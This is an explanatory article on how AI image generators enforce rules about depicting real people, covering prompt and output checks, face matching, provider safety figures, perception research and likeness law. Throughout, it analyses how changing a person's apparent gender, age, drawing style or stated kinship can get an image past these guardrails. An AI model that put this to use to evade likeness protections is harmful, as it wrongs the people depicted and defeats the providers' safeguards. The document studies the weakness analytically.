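# Changing a Person's Gender, Age, Style or Kinship to Defeat AI Image Rules About Real People

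## What is an identity-based content rule, and how is it enforced?

Text-to-image models produce pictures from written descriptions, and many can also alter a photograph. The companies that offer them restrict what users may make. Most of the restrictions concern what a picture contains, such as nudity or gore, but some depend on who is in it. For example, a provider may allow a picture of a man asleep on a park bench with a bottle beside him but forbid it if the man is a particular senator.

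An *identity-based content rule* allows or forbids an image based on which real person it depicts, and sometimes also on what it shows that person doing. A *protected person* is a real person the rule covers. A *guardrail* is any mechanism that enforces a content rule, whether by checking the request, checking the image or altering the model.

An identity-based content rule restricts images according to who they depict, so a moderator must know who the subject is to apply it, whereas a rule against gore can be applied just by looking at the picture. People can recognize a familiar face despite many changes. Apparent gender, age and drawing style are *surface attributes*, which can change while the person stays recognizable. When a request changes them, or presents the subject as somebody's relative, and viewers still recognize the same person, the change is an *identity-preserving transformation*.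 Guardrails sometimes fail on the resulting pictures, partly because of how providers write the rule and where in the system they apply it.

Providers write identity-based content rules in two forms. Some ban any depiction of the person, while others allow ordinary pictures but forbid certain situations, such as nudity, crime or a fabricated news event. Enforcing an outright ban requires deciding whether the image shows the person. Enforcing a ban on situations also requires judging the scene, and a mistake about either the face or the scene can lead to the wrong decision.

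### Whom providers protect

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has used both forms. Its *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), a public safety document for the image model ChatGPT used at the time, shows that the company aimed to keep public figures out of its pictures altogether. In March 2025, OpenAI introduced a new image generator and narrowed the general rule to a ban on certain situations. Under the policy in its *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), ChatGPT could depict adult public figures, but guardrails restricted violent, hateful or erotic material, instructions for illicit activities, and photorealistic pictures of public figures who are minors. Public figures could also opt out, which restored the ban on depiction for them individually.

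In a launch-week blog post, Reservoir Samples' *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, OpenAI's head of model behavior explained that the company did not want to decide who was "important enough" for protection, so it let anyone its models can depict choose whether to be protected. Willison (2025), in *Introducing 4o Image Generation*, wondered whether public figures would rush to seek that protection.

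It is unclear whether the opt-out still exists. OpenAI's *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025), last updated in July of that year, linked to a form for it. The *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) and *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), which cover OpenAI's later generators, do not mention it. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, prohibits using a person's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". The clause expressly includes photorealistic images and voices but leaves open whether a cartoon could ever confuse authenticity.

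OpenAI chose the opposite default for video. When it launched its video generator, Sora 2, the company blocked text requests for public figures and any video containing a real person, except for users who had consented through a feature named cameo, according to OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025). Despite this opt-in policy, users of the invitation-only release generated the likeness of the actor Bryan Cranston in the first weeks. OpenAI expressed regret in a joint statement with Cranston, talent agencies and the American actors' union, SAG-AFTRA (2025). It then strengthened the guardrails and also blocked the likeness of Martin Luther King, while maintaining that users have a free speech interest in depicting historical figures, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI puts more guardrails on celebrity likenesses after Cranston leads pushback*.

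By March 2026, people who had lent their likeness to Sora could turn on a stricter setting that, among other effects, limited major changes to their appearance, according to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026). This was unusual because the rule itself covered altered looks. OpenAI has since closed the Sora app, on April 26, 2026, and set September 24 as the end date for developers' access, according to its *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*.

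In July 2026, Meta, which owns Instagram, tried an opt-out default and dropped it within days. Its Muse Image model launched on July 7 with a feature that let users mention an Instagram account and bring that profile into a picture (Tubefilter, 2026). The feature worked with any adult's public account (Axios, *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent*, 2026). It was on by default and did not notify the person depicted (Identity Theft Resource Center, *The Weekly Breach Breakdown*, 2026). The talent agency CAA demanded "clear, documented consent" (Ray, *CAA Calls on Meta to Tighten Muse AI Likeness Protections*, 2026), and SAG-AFTRA urged Instagram users to opt out. Meta removed the feature on July 10, conceding that it had "missed the mark" (Euronext, *Meta scraps AI image feature days after launch following privacy backlash*). An undated Meta help page, *How to create images and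 videos of yourself or others*, describes a consent-based arrangement in which users photograph themselves in the app and choose whether anyone else may use the result.

The dispute over Muse was about consent, but the feature's account tags also identified exactly whose face was going into the picture. Most requests have no such tag, so the guardrail has to determine the person's identity from text or images.

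### From words to a picture

A text-to-image system starts with a text encoder, a neural network that splits the request into short pieces called tokens and turns each one into a long list of numbers. A token's numbers depend on the tokens around it, so "bank" gets different numbers beside "river" than beside "loan".

A second network makes the picture under the influence of those numbers. In a diffusion model it learns to do this by removing noise. Engineers take a captioned training picture x₀, mix it with random static ε, and train the network to estimate the static from the mixture and the caption. The mixture at step t is

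x_t = √ᾱ_t · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

where ᾱ_t falls from nearly 1 (an almost clean picture) to nearly 0 (almost pure static) as t grows. Generation runs the other way. The program begins with static, as OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024) describes for video, then estimates the noise, removes part of it and repeats, often some dozens of times. Many systems make two estimates at each step, one with the request and one without it, and exaggerate the difference by a factor w greater than 1:

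ε̂ = ε_without + w · (ε_with − ε_without)

The larger w is, the more closely the picture follows the words.

A person's name enters this process only as numbers from the encoder. The program never looks it up in a register of people. If the training data contained many photographs captioned with that name, the numbers shift the noise estimates toward that person's features. Other words can produce the same shift if they accompanied the same face often enough in training. OpenAI saw this in an early version of DALL·E 3, a diffusion model. In a trial with more than 100,000 requests, the model occasionally produced public figures whom nobody had asked for by name, and OpenAI published examples in which ChatGPT had already removed the name from the request.

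Not every generator uses diffusion. OpenAI describes the 2025 ChatGPT generator as autoregressive, which means it computes each piece of its output from the request and the pieces before it. The cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 do not disclose a design. The difference between the two designs matters little here, because in both the link between a name and a face is a learned association spread through the network.

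### How software compares two faces

Software that recognizes faces relies on a *face embedding*, a list of numbers (often 512 of them) that a neural network computes from a picture of a face. Training adjusts the network until pictures of one person lie close together and pictures of different people lie far apart. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity. For two embeddings a and b,

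cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The numerator multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the products, and the denominator removes the effect of the lists' lengths. The result is 1 when the lists point in the same direction, around 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 at the lowest.

An operator then picks a *match threshold*, the similarity score above which the software counts two embeddings as the same person. With an illustrative threshold of 0.40, two photographs of one woman that score 0.62 match, but a cartoon of her that scores 0.31 against one of those photographs does not. Lowering the threshold to 0.30 would catch the cartoon but also produce more *false matches*, in which the software counts two different people as one. Measurements of how often real systems err on changed faces come later.

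This type of guardrail also requires the provider to hold at least one reference picture of each protected person for comparison. A consent scheme like cameo collects these pictures when people enroll, and an opt-out form could do the same. A ban on "public figures" as a class doesn't provide any pictures, so someone has to list the people it covers and gather their photographs.

### Where providers apply the rule

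A request passes several guardrails on its way to becoming a picture, and each works from different evidence.

The *prompt check* runs before the image is generated, so in the simplest case it uses only text. For DALL·E 3, OpenAI combined refusals by ChatGPT, a message classifier, lists of blocked names and automatic rewriting that removed the names of public figures. A blocklist can catch only names, but a language model may also infer a person from a description. OpenAI uses language models for policy checks at this stage in Images 2.5. Any check that uses only text still has to predict which face the generator will produce. Testers of DALL·E 3 found that suggestive descriptions without a name could produce images of known public figures.

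A separate check covers uploaded photographs. The guardrail has only the image, usually without a name, and whatever the user says about it. In its last months, Sora let people animate photographs of family and friends once they had attested that everyone in the picture consented. Like a claim that the subject is a cousin, this attestation is the user's own statement, and the photograph cannot confirm it.

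Such a guardrail may need little information about identity. For its 2025 generator, OpenAI built a classifier that sorts uploads into photorealistic child, photorealistic adult, and no photorealistic person, so that it could refuse edits of children's photographs. OpenAI tuned the classifier to label doubtful cases as children. On a set of nearly 4,000 images, it found 97% of the photorealistic children, and 80% of the images it labeled as photorealistic children were labeled correctly. The labels describe surface attributes, namely apparent age and photographic style, rather than who the person is, so they suit a rule about children but would be useless for a rule about one politician.

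Uploads matter more as generators get better at keeping a face intact. When Willison gave the 2025 model a selfie and asked for a bear beside him, it garbled the lettering on his shirt and added an earbud, but he was still clearly recognizable. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) advertises better preservation of the subjects in reference photos, on services where people make more than 3 billion images a week. Most customers want edits to preserve identity, so for Images 2.5 OpenAI looks for malicious edits by analyzing the uploaded image and the written request together, because a photo and a request that each look innocent can still produce a forbidden picture.

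The next step is the *output check*, which examines the finished picture before the user sees it, so it can catch a face that the request didn't mention. OpenAI uses what it calls a safety reasoning model, trained to interpret both text and images under its content policies. OpenAI has not made public how the model identifies people in a picture. The cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 don't mention face embeddings, reference photographs or a list of protected faces. If the model relies on what it learned in training, it may recognize a senator but have no basis for recognizing an obscure person who has asked for protection.

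The remaining option is to change the generator itself. A provider can filter the training data, as OpenAI does to reduce personal information, or train the model to steer a bad request toward a harmless picture. Researchers have also developed *concept erasure*, which alters a trained model, or its internal activity, so that it no longer produces a chosen concept, such as a particular person. These methods act on the learned association between words and faces instead of checking each request or picture.

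Adding guardrails can make a system refuse more legitimate requests. OpenAI ran tests of its 2025 generator that were based on the work of outside testers. Adding refusals by the chat model to the prompt and output checks raised the system's safety score from 0.955 to 0.971, but lowered its score for not refusing acceptable requests from 0.941 to 0.856. On prompts modeled on everyday use, the same addition changed each score by only 0.003.

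### What OpenAI's figures measure

The most detailed public numbers on how the layers work together come from the Images 2.0 card of April 2026. OpenAI wrote prompts meant to produce forbidden pictures in every category it tracks, and ran them in the standard mode and in a "thinking" mode that reasons and uses tools before it produces an image. An automated grader judged each picture ten times, and OpenAI used the consensus to decide whether the picture broke policy. OpenAI then checked whether the prompt layer or the image layer would have caught each violating picture.

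| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Judged violating | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Violating, caught by image layer | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
| Violating, caught by prompt layer | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
| Violating, caught by at least one | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Violating, missed by both | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |

The thinking column has more pictures because the first run produced so few violations that OpenAI repeated the prompts.

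In standard mode, the image layer alone caught 129 violating pictures and the prompt layer alone caught 60, which is a good reason to have both. In thinking mode, 99.2% of pictures were harmless or blocked, nearly the same as the 99.1% in standard mode. OpenAI trained the thinking-mode model to turn adversarial requests into safe ones, so it makes far fewer violating pictures. But one in eight of those gets past both layers, compared with about one in twenty-five in standard mode. Perhaps the violations that remain after this training are less obvious and so harder for any check to catch, but the card doesn't establish this.

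OpenAI released Images 2.5 in September 2026 as two models, Sunburst and Flare. It reported that 1.09% of adversarial prompts to Sunburst and 1.41% of those to Flare ended with the user seeing an unsafe picture, compared with 1.64% for Images 2.0 on the same test. None of these differences was statistically significant. OpenAI counts fabricated or compromising depictions of real people in a category called "Other", along with religious figures, religious satire, jailbreak attempts and image-based requests. The rates in that category were 1.64% for Sunburst, 1.53% for Flare and 2.08% for Images 2.0, but nobody outside the company can tell how much of that comes from depictions of real people.

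Neither card gives a separate figure for likeness or reports a test of requests that change a person's gender, age, style or stated kinship. OpenAI came closer to measuring likeness with DALL·E 3, when it ran 500 synthetic requests for public figures and used a vision model with human review to identify the faces. Public figures appeared in 2.5% of the early version's pictures and in none of the launch version's. On 500 harder prompts from the trial, the launch version produced them about 0.7% of the time. The Sora 2 card has a row for sexual content that uses a likeness, where the filters blocked 98.4% of unsafe outputs. That figure measures how well the filters stop sexual content and doesn't show whether they identified the person.

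A picture counts as a violation only if the automated grader flags it. If the grader failed to recognize a protected person under a changed age or style, the picture would be recorded as safe and the score would improve. Results also depend on the prompts and the standard used. According to NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d'images d'OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026), OpenAI's new generator produced images carrying false claims about candidates in the US midterm elections in 80% of cases. That test and OpenAI's own measure different things, so the 80% cannot be compared with the 1%.

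### An older face, drawn in ink

Suppose a famous 45-year-old television gardener has asked a provider to allow no pictures of her. A user wants a birthday card for an aunt who never misses the gardener's program, and the generator returns a cartoon of the gardener at about eighty, white-haired and smiling, with a prize pumpkin in her arms. The cartoon is not unkind. No photograph of the gardener looks like it, but the aunt recognizes her immediately.

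A rule against confusing people about authenticity would probably allow the card, since nobody will mistake it for a photograph. The gardener's request was broader and covers both the card and a plain portrait. A guardrail that blocks the portrait but allows the card gives different results for the same woman when only her apparent age and the style of the drawing have changed.

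## When is a changed picture still a picture of the same person?

The aunt who recognized the gardener on her birthday card was applying the standard that a picture shows a person if people who know that person recognize them in it. Courts and legislatures apply other standards. Judges have found a celebrity's identity in a lookalike's face, an imitated singing voice and a robot, while several recent legal texts on AI pictures cover only images realistic enough to pass for genuine. So viewers and the law can disagree in either direction about whether a picture shows a particular person.

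Researchers can measure the viewers' standard by showing the picture to people who know the person. *Recognizability* is the share of these viewers who identify the person. It matters that they know the person, because people recognize familiar faces far better than strangers' faces.

### Known faces and strangers' faces

McCaffery, Robertson and colleagues (2018), in *Individual differences in face identity processing*, gave students 40 pairs of photographs of strangers and asked whether each pair showed one person or two. All the faces looked straight ahead with a neutral expression, and the two photographs in each pair were taken only minutes apart with different cameras. The students answered correctly 82% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

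*What happens to our representation of identity as familiar faces age?* (Laurence, Baker and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier experiment in which people were remarkably accurate at matching yearbook portraits of their former classmates to photographs taken 24 to 26 years later.

The usual explanation, summarized in *How robust is familiar face recognition?* (Chapman, Hawkins-Elder and Susilo, 2018), is that we have seen a familiar face in many kinds of light, from many angles and with many expressions, but know a stranger's face from only one or a few images. From a single photograph, a viewer can't tell which details belong to the person and which come from the lighting or the lens. Psychologists disagree about what we remember from seeing a face many times. One account is that we remember an average of everything we saw, in which differences in lighting cancel out and the stable features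 remain. Another is that we also remember how that particular face varies.

Viewers discount some differences between pictures even when they don't know the person. In *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives*, Guo, Schütt and colleagues (2026) had 864 people arrange pairs of synthetic faces by how alike they looked, and compared the results with six neural networks trained for different tasks. The networks that best predicted people's judgments were trained to work out a face's underlying shape and lighting, to identify faces or to classify objects. Guo and colleagues conclude that human face perception discounts nuisance variation such as pose, though none of the networks fully explained the judgments. They did not change anyone's age or gender, so the study doesn't show whether viewers discount those changes too.

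### A younger or older face

For age, the answer depends on whether the viewer has seen the person at both ages. Laurence and colleagues showed 43 people with an average age of 67 photographs of celebrities over 60 who had also been famous when young, such as Meryl Streep. Some photographs were recent, and others were taken 30 to 40 years earlier. Out of every eight celebrities, participants identified 6.0 to 6.2 from the recent photographs and 6.05 from the earlier ones. The team had excluded six people who recognized very few faces, which makes the recognition rates slightly too high but should affect the comparison between ages less.

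The same participants later decided, as quickly as they could, whether a face was famous. They took an average of 1,249 milliseconds for celebrities they had not seen earlier in the session and 1,117 for those they had seen in a different recent photograph. Seeing a photograph of the celebrity when young helped about as much, with an average of 1,141 milliseconds, not significantly slower than 1,117. In a second experiment, 37 older adults looked at one celebrity for five seconds and then judged blends of two. The first picture biased their judgment about as strongly when it and the blends came from different decades. Laurence and colleagues infer that people keep one memory of a familiar face, spanning decades.

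McCaffery and colleagues got a very different result with viewers who had known only the adult face. They asked students in Aberdeen to identify 40 celebrities from photographs taken in childhood or adolescence, before the celebrities were famous. The students then saw adult photographs of the same people, so that the score counted only those they knew. From the early photographs, they recognized 27% of the celebrities they knew. The two studies differ in more than the viewers' experience, because a face's proportions also change more in childhood than in adulthood. Still, 27% is well above what guessing names would achieve, so a childhood version of a celebrity remains identifiable to a substantial minority of fans.

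Recognizability depends on who those fans are. Individual scores varied widely, and students who were better at memorizing new faces also tended to do better with the childhood pictures (a correlation of 0.53). A panel of people who are unusually good with faces would therefore find a picture more recognizable than an average panel would.

The gardener's birthday card falls between the two experiments because her fans know the adult face that the artist or program started from, but nobody has ever seen her at eighty.

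### A changed gender

Researchers who alter faces by computer often treat each face as a list of numbers that describes its shape and coloring. Let f be one person's list, and let g be the average female face minus the average male face. Adding some multiple of g makes any face look more female, and subtracting it makes the face look more male:

f′ = f + s · g

The same g serves for everybody. If two men both undergo the full change, the difference between their lists stays exactly what it was, because (f₁ + g) − (f₂ + g) = f₁ − f₂. One man's long nose and the other's wide-set eyes both come through. Blending someone with another person h works differently:

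f′ = (1 − b) · f + b · h

As b grows, the first person's peculiarities fade and the other's replace them.

In *Personally familiar faces*, Bülthoff and Zhao (2019) tested whether people could pick out a colleague's true face from versions blended with a stranger's face or made more masculine or feminine. They made 3D scans of colleagues at a Max Planck institute in Germany and produced ten altered versions of each. They gave 38 other colleagues the person's name and asked them to pick the true face out of the eleven. With blends, viewers of male faces chose the true one most often, and they chose blends containing 30% or more of a stranger less often than chance. With gender changes, their choices for the ten male faces spread almost evenly from much more masculine to much more feminine versions. Only the most feminine version, halfway to a female counterpart, was chosen less often than chance.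 Viewers were more selective with the seven female faces, avoiding the three most masculine versions and leaning toward versions somewhat more feminine than the real woman.

An analysis of the images ruled out the explanation that the gender versions were simply more alike. People seem to remember precisely what is distinctive about a face, but only loosely how masculine or feminine it is. However, participants had to choose the best likeness of a named colleague, which is different from recognizing someone without help. *Hey, that's you (and not your brother)!*, a plain-language account of the work from the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics, adds that participants could quickly match the altered pictures to individual people. It suggests that viewers may treat such alterations like changes of expression, which do not make a face someone else's.

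A full swap is a harder test. In *Varying sex and identity of faces affects face categorization differently*, Bülthoff, Manno and Zhao (2023) swapped the sex of 15 colleagues' faces. They applied all of g to the men but only 65% of it to the women, because people tend to call doubtful faces male. Viewers then judged whether each face looked male or female, going by looks alone. The 24 viewers who knew the colleagues and the 23 who did not were about equally accurate on the original faces, but those who knew them made clearly more mistakes on the swapped faces. If the swap had made the colleagues unrecognizable, knowing them should have made no difference. These viewers probably recognized a male colleague in a female-looking face, for example, and could not ignore that he was a man. The evidence is indirect, because nobody had to name the faces, and the viewers who knew the colleagues had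 looked at every original scan twice just before the test.

*Attractiveness Evaluation and Identity of Self-face* reports an experiment in which viewers watched a face change step by step toward a fully masculine or fully feminine one and said when it stopped looking like the person. Viewers also watched the sequence in reverse, and the paper averages the two turning points. For male viewers looking at other people's faces, the averages lay between 48% and 58% of the way. When another man's face became more feminine, these viewers stopped recognizing him at 62%, but when they started from the feminine end, they didn't recognize him until the face had changed back to 34%. Someone who sees an altered picture without having seen the original is in a position more like that of viewers who started from the feminine end.

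In *Manipulating Face Gender*, on the other hand, feminizing male faces made viewers slower and less accurate at judging gender but no worse at recognizing the faces. The two findings may conflict less than they appear to, because one experiment tested whether a face still looked like someone and the other tested whether viewers recognized it. People can recognize a face from a poor likeness.

The strongest result on the other side comes from *Discriminately Decreasing Discriminability with Learned Image Filters* (Whitehill and Movellan, 2011), which describes a filter trained to remove gender cues from a photograph while leaving the smile visible. Filtering reduced how often workers on a crowdsourcing site could pick out the male face in a male-female pair from 98% to 58%, where chance was 50%. Ten workers then tried to match filtered faces to their originals, choosing from ten candidates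 each time. Their majority vote was right 15% of the time, against 10% for guessing. With unfiltered faces, every worker scored 100%. Whitehill and Movellan suggest that gender may be one of the main ways faces differ, so that removing it also removes much of the identity.

The 15% figure is not good evidence about gender swaps. The filter erased gender cues, whereas a swap replaces them and can leave everything else unchanged. The pictures measured only 16 by 16 pixels, and a reconstruction step pulled each one toward the average face, which removes individual detail of every kind. The workers saw faces from a photo collection, and nothing indicates that they knew any of them. There were also only 20 filtered questions, so 15% means three correct answers, where guessing would give two. The experiment shows that one can destroy gender and identity together in a tiny picture of a stranger,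 but it does not show that a well-made swap hides a famous face.

### A drawn face

A change of style can leave the geometry of a face alone and alter only its colors, lines and texture. A caricature alters the geometry as well, in a particular direction. If m is the average face, then

f′ = m + k · (f − m), with k greater than 1

so that whatever distinguishes the person from the average grows larger. A long nose gets longer. Values of k below 1 produce the opposite, an anti-caricature, which drifts toward the average.

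In principle, then, a caricature could be easier to recognize than a photograph. Cao, Liao and Yuan (2018), in *CariGANs*, found something like this while testing a program that turns photographs into caricatures. Participants saw a caricature and tried to pick the person from five portrait photographs. The other four photographs showed people similar in sex, age and details such as glasses. Each of the 60 questions drew 28 responses. Hand-drawn caricatures produced the most correct answers, ahead even of a program whose output stayed close to a photograph. Cao and colleagues guess that this is because professional artists exaggerate the most distinctive features. Their own program came close behind, and programs whose visual errors garbled the facial features did worst. Viewers had little trouble with the drawing style as long as the features survived.

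*Exemplar-Based 3D Portrait Stylization* (Han, Ye and colleagues, 2021) measured recognition in a similar task. Its program takes a photograph and a work of art and produces a 3D head in the style of the artwork. For 16 such heads, 29 viewers picked the source photograph from five candidates 86.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The choice was not trivial, because the wrong candidates were the most similar faces that software could find. But the correct answer was the same photograph the program had used, so its expression or coloring may have helped viewers identify it.

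Both tasks show the viewer the photographs, which makes them easier than recognizing a drawing from memory. They are also harder in one way, because a viewer who does not know the subjects has only a few photographs to go on. An 86.8% success rate at matching therefore does not measure how recognizable a stylized face is, but it does show that such a face can retain plenty of identifying information.

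Studies disagree on whether caricature improves recognition. *fMRI evidence that hyper-caricatured faces activate object-selective cortex* cites a series of studies in which caricatured line drawings and photographs were easier to recognize. *Effects of Caricaturing in Shape or Color on Familiarity Decisions* found that caricature helped with unfamiliar faces but not familiar ones, whereas *The effect of caricaturing on the esthetic appeal of familiar faces* cites an earlier finding that the advantage disappears when faces are relatively unfamiliar. Bülthoff and Zhao's colleagues preferred slight anti-caricatures to both the true face and the caricatures. But the caricatures had blotchy skin, and when a follow-up study exaggerated only the shape, people mostly chose the true face.

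Viewing conditions may explain part of the disagreement. Caricature seems to help most when recognition is difficult, as with a very brief glimpse or a line drawing, which gives the viewer less information than a photograph. A clear picture of a well-known face is already easy to recognize, so caricature can add little. The safer conclusion is that a competent caricature keeps the person recognizable and sometimes makes them easier to recognize.

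### A supposed relative

Calling the subject somebody's brother doesn't change the picture. If the generator draws the protected person's face, viewers who know that face have the same evidence of who it is with or without the label, though some may believe the label. None of the experiments described here tested how the label affects viewers.

A generator could also do what was asked and draw a new face with a family resemblance. That would be closer to Bülthoff and Zhao's blends, where mixing in 30% of a stranger's face was enough to make viewers reject a picture as the best likeness. *Facial creation*, a study that placed strangers' features on the faces of celebrities and lecturers, put the theoretical boundary between the old identity and a new one at two replaced features. The eyes and hair mattered most, and the eyebrows and nose least. A picture of a true sibling can therefore stop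 being a picture of the protected person after only a few changes.

Viewers who know a person can recognize them almost as well at a different adult age, if they have seen them at both ages. When the face is changed back to a child's, perhaps one in four can still name it. A moderate change in gender usually leaves the person recognizable. Many acquaintances could probably still recognize the person after a full swap, but the evidence is indirect, and a direct naming experiment would be valuable. A drawing still shows the same person if it preserves their features. Viewers who do not know the person may fail to match even two ordinary photographs of them, so their failure to identify an altered picture is weak evidence that it no longer shows that person.

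### What courts have accepted as a likeness

In the United States, the older law on this subject grew mainly out of advertising. The right of publicity protects people against unauthorized commercial use of their name, likeness, voice or other identifying attributes. *Is This Real?*, a September 2026 overview by the law firm Wiley Rein, applies the same principle to synthetic media, which "so often trades on the recognizability of a real person". Four cases from the 1980s and 1990s show how much of a person's identity a court may require.

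In *Onassis v. Christian Dior* (1984), the fashion house had advertised with a photograph of a wedding party that included a secretary who closely resembled Jacqueline Kennedy Onassis. New York law barred the commercial use of a person's "portrait or picture" without consent. The photograph didn't show Onassis, but the secretary's overall look identified her. The court granted an injunction because it read "portrait or picture" to cover any representation that conveyed Onassis's likeness to the public.

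The judge in *Allen v. National Video* (1985) was more cautious. A video rental chain had run advertisements showing a look-alike of the director Woody Allen, with tousled hair and heavy black glasses, next to tapes of Allen's films. The judge declined to rule without a trial that this was Allen's portrait or picture, since people might see only a man who resembled him. She decided the case for Allen under federal trademark law instead, because customers were likely to think he had endorsed the chain. She allowed the look-alike to keep working in advertisements that made clear he was not Allen. This leaves some room for a "sibling" label, provided it actually prevents confusion.

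The next case, *Midler v. Ford* (1988), concerned an imitated voice rather than a picture. Ford's advertising agency wanted the singer Bette Midler for a commercial, and when she declined, it hired one of her former backing singers to imitate her. A federal appeals court found that California's likeness statute did not help Midler, because the voice in the commercial was someone else's and "likeness" meant a visual image. But the court held that deliberately imitating a well-known singer's distinctive voice to sell a product violated her rights under the state's judge-made law.

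*White v. Samsung* (1992) went furthest. Samsung had advertised video recorders with a robot in a blond wig, evening gown and jewelry, posed beside the letter board of the game show *Wheel of Fortune*. The show's hostess, Vanna White, sued. The same appeals court agreed with Samsung that a robot with mechanical features was not White's "likeness" under the statute. But it let her broader claim proceed, because the details together left little doubt about whom the advertisement was meant to depict. Judge Alex Kozinski of the same court later objected that the ruling gave celebrities control over anything that merely reminded the public of them.

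By the reasoning in *White*, an advertiser who changed a celebrity's gender or age could still be liable if the costume and setting pointed to that celebrity. The experiments with viewers mostly showed isolated faces, so they offer no comparable evidence about costume and setting. The legal cases concern commercial use, which limits their relevance to image generators, which people also use for private images such as a birthday card for an aunt.

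### Four definitions for AI pictures

Newer texts address synthetic pictures directly and do not all depend on advertising. Four of them show how differently legislators can draw the line.

The US TAKE IT DOWN Act, in force since May 2025, covers only intimate pictures. It makes publishing certain nonconsensual ones a crime, and gave platforms until May 2026 to set up a process for removing reported pictures within 48 hours. For the Act to apply, the person must be identifiable by face, likeness or another distinguishing characteristic, such as a birthmark. A computer-made picture must also be, to a reasonable person, "indistinguishable from an authentic visual depiction of the individual".

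The NO FAKES bill, reintroduced in both houses of Congress in April 2025, would give everyone a federal right over digital replicas of their voice and visual likeness. It defines a replica as a "highly realistic" computer-generated representation that is "readily identifiable" as that person.

The EU AI Act defines a deep fake as AI-made or AI-altered content that resembles existing persons, objects, places, entities or events and "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful". The Act requires people who use AI systems professionally to disclose that such content is artificial, but does not ban it. It set August 2, 2026 as the start date for this duty, which does not cover personal use, such as making a card at home.

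In July 2025, Denmark's government sent out for consultation a draft copyright law that would bar people from sharing realistic digital imitations of a person's characteristics, such as appearance or voice, without that person's consent. The planned start date was March 31, 2026, and protection would last until 50 years after the person's death.

The table applies each wording to four versions of a picture. Its answers are interpretations of the text, and a court could disagree, especially where the answer depends on how many people recognize the face.

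| Version | TAKE IT DOWN (intimate pictures only) | NO FAKES bill | EU AI Act | Danish draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photorealistic, gender swapped | Doubtful | Yes, if readily identifiable | Probably | Uncertain |
| Photorealistic, younger | Probably | Yes, if readily identifiable | Yes | Probably |
| Obvious cartoon or ink drawing | No | No | Normally no | No |
| Photorealistic, same face, labeled a sibling | Probably | Probably | Probably | Probably |

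The texts differ most on gender swaps. Under TAKE IT DOWN, a prosecutor would have to argue that a realistic picture of a woman is indistinguishable from an authentic picture of a particular man, which is hard even if all his friends recognize him. The NO FAKES definition covers highly realistic pictures in which people can readily identify him, and a good swap could meet both conditions. The European wording may be broader still. It requires the content to resemble an existing person and look authentic, but does not expressly require viewers to believe they are seeing that person, so a convincing photograph of an invented sister could qualify.

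A younger version is easier to count as a picture of the same person, because it can pass for an old photograph. If an intimate picture makes the person look like a minor, US laws on child sexual abuse material may also apply. None of the four definitions makes an exception for a false statement about who the subject is, such as a label calling the subject the person's sibling. That label could still be evidence that viewers would not mistake the picture for an authentic one of the protected person, much as a clear disclaimer was for Allen's look-alike.

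All four exclude obvious cartoons because each requires some form of realism, so none of them covers the gardener's card.

### Where parody changes the answer

Under the right of publicity, drawing someone does not by itself remove the need for consent. In *Comedy III v. Saderup* (2001), the California Supreme Court ruled against an artist who sold charcoal portraits of the Three Stooges on prints and T-shirts. The portraits were skillful but literal, and their value came mainly from the comedians' fame. Two years later, in *Winter v. DC Comics*, the same court protected a comic book that had turned the musicians Johnny and Edgar Winter into villainous half-worm brothers. Readers could tell who had inspired the characters, but the artists had transformed them enough to make something new, and the court did not require the comic to be a parody in the strict sense.

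Changing a person's gender or age could count toward such a transformation if it helps create a new character or a joke. Changing only the hair and jaw of an otherwise literal portrait would probably not be enough. Humor does not always excuse an advertiser. Samsung called its robot a parody, but the court said the joke's main purpose was to sell video recorders.

The newer laws and proposals treat satire and parody differently. The NO FAKES bill exempts genuine satire and parody, along with news and commentary, but not sexually explicit replicas. TAKE IT DOWN has no parody exception, but when the person depicted is an adult, its criminal provision excludes depictions that are a matter of public concern and applies only if the publisher intended or caused harm. The EU AI Act still requires disclosure for evidently satirical or artistic works, but lets the maker disclose in a way that does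 not spoil the work. The Danish draft exempts caricature, satire, parody and social criticism, unless the imitation amounts to misinformation that seriously threatens other people's rights or important interests.

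## Why can a change of gender, age, style or kinship defeat the rule?

A guardrail may block the gardener's portrait but allow her birthday card because the guardrail and the generator rely on different evidence. Changing the gender, age, style or stated kinship can remove the evidence the guardrail relies on while leaving what the generator needs to draw her face.

### When an allowed picture counts as a failure

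Let x be a request, including any uploaded photograph. I(x) is the person viewers recognize in the resulting picture, and g(x) is the guardrail's verdict, either block or allow. (This g has nothing to do with the gender shift g in the previous section.) T is a change to the request, and Tx is the changed request. The rule fails when

I(Tx) = I(x), g(x) = block and g(Tx) = allow

although the rule still forbids what the new picture shows that person doing.

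If viewers no longer recognize the person, I has changed, and the guardrail may be correct to allow the picture. It is also correct to allow the picture if the rule covers only realistic images and T has turned a photograph into an ink drawing. If the guardrail also allowed the original request, it had already failed to detect the person or the scene, so T did not cause the failure.

Recognizability is the share of viewers who recognize the person, so anyone who applies the formula has to choose a cut-off, which the notation doesn't show. The childhood photographs in McCaffery and colleagues' experiment would count as pictures of the same celebrities at a cut-off of one fifth, but not at one half.

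Developers build generators to keep I constant under T. For example, *TeLL Me what you cant see* (2025) proposes a tool for police work that uses PhotoMaker, an open-source generator that encodes the subject's photograph and the written request separately. A small network merges the encoded photograph with the part of the encoded text that states the kind of subject, and the result guides the diffusion model. The request can therefore specify a different appearance while the photograph still supplies the face.

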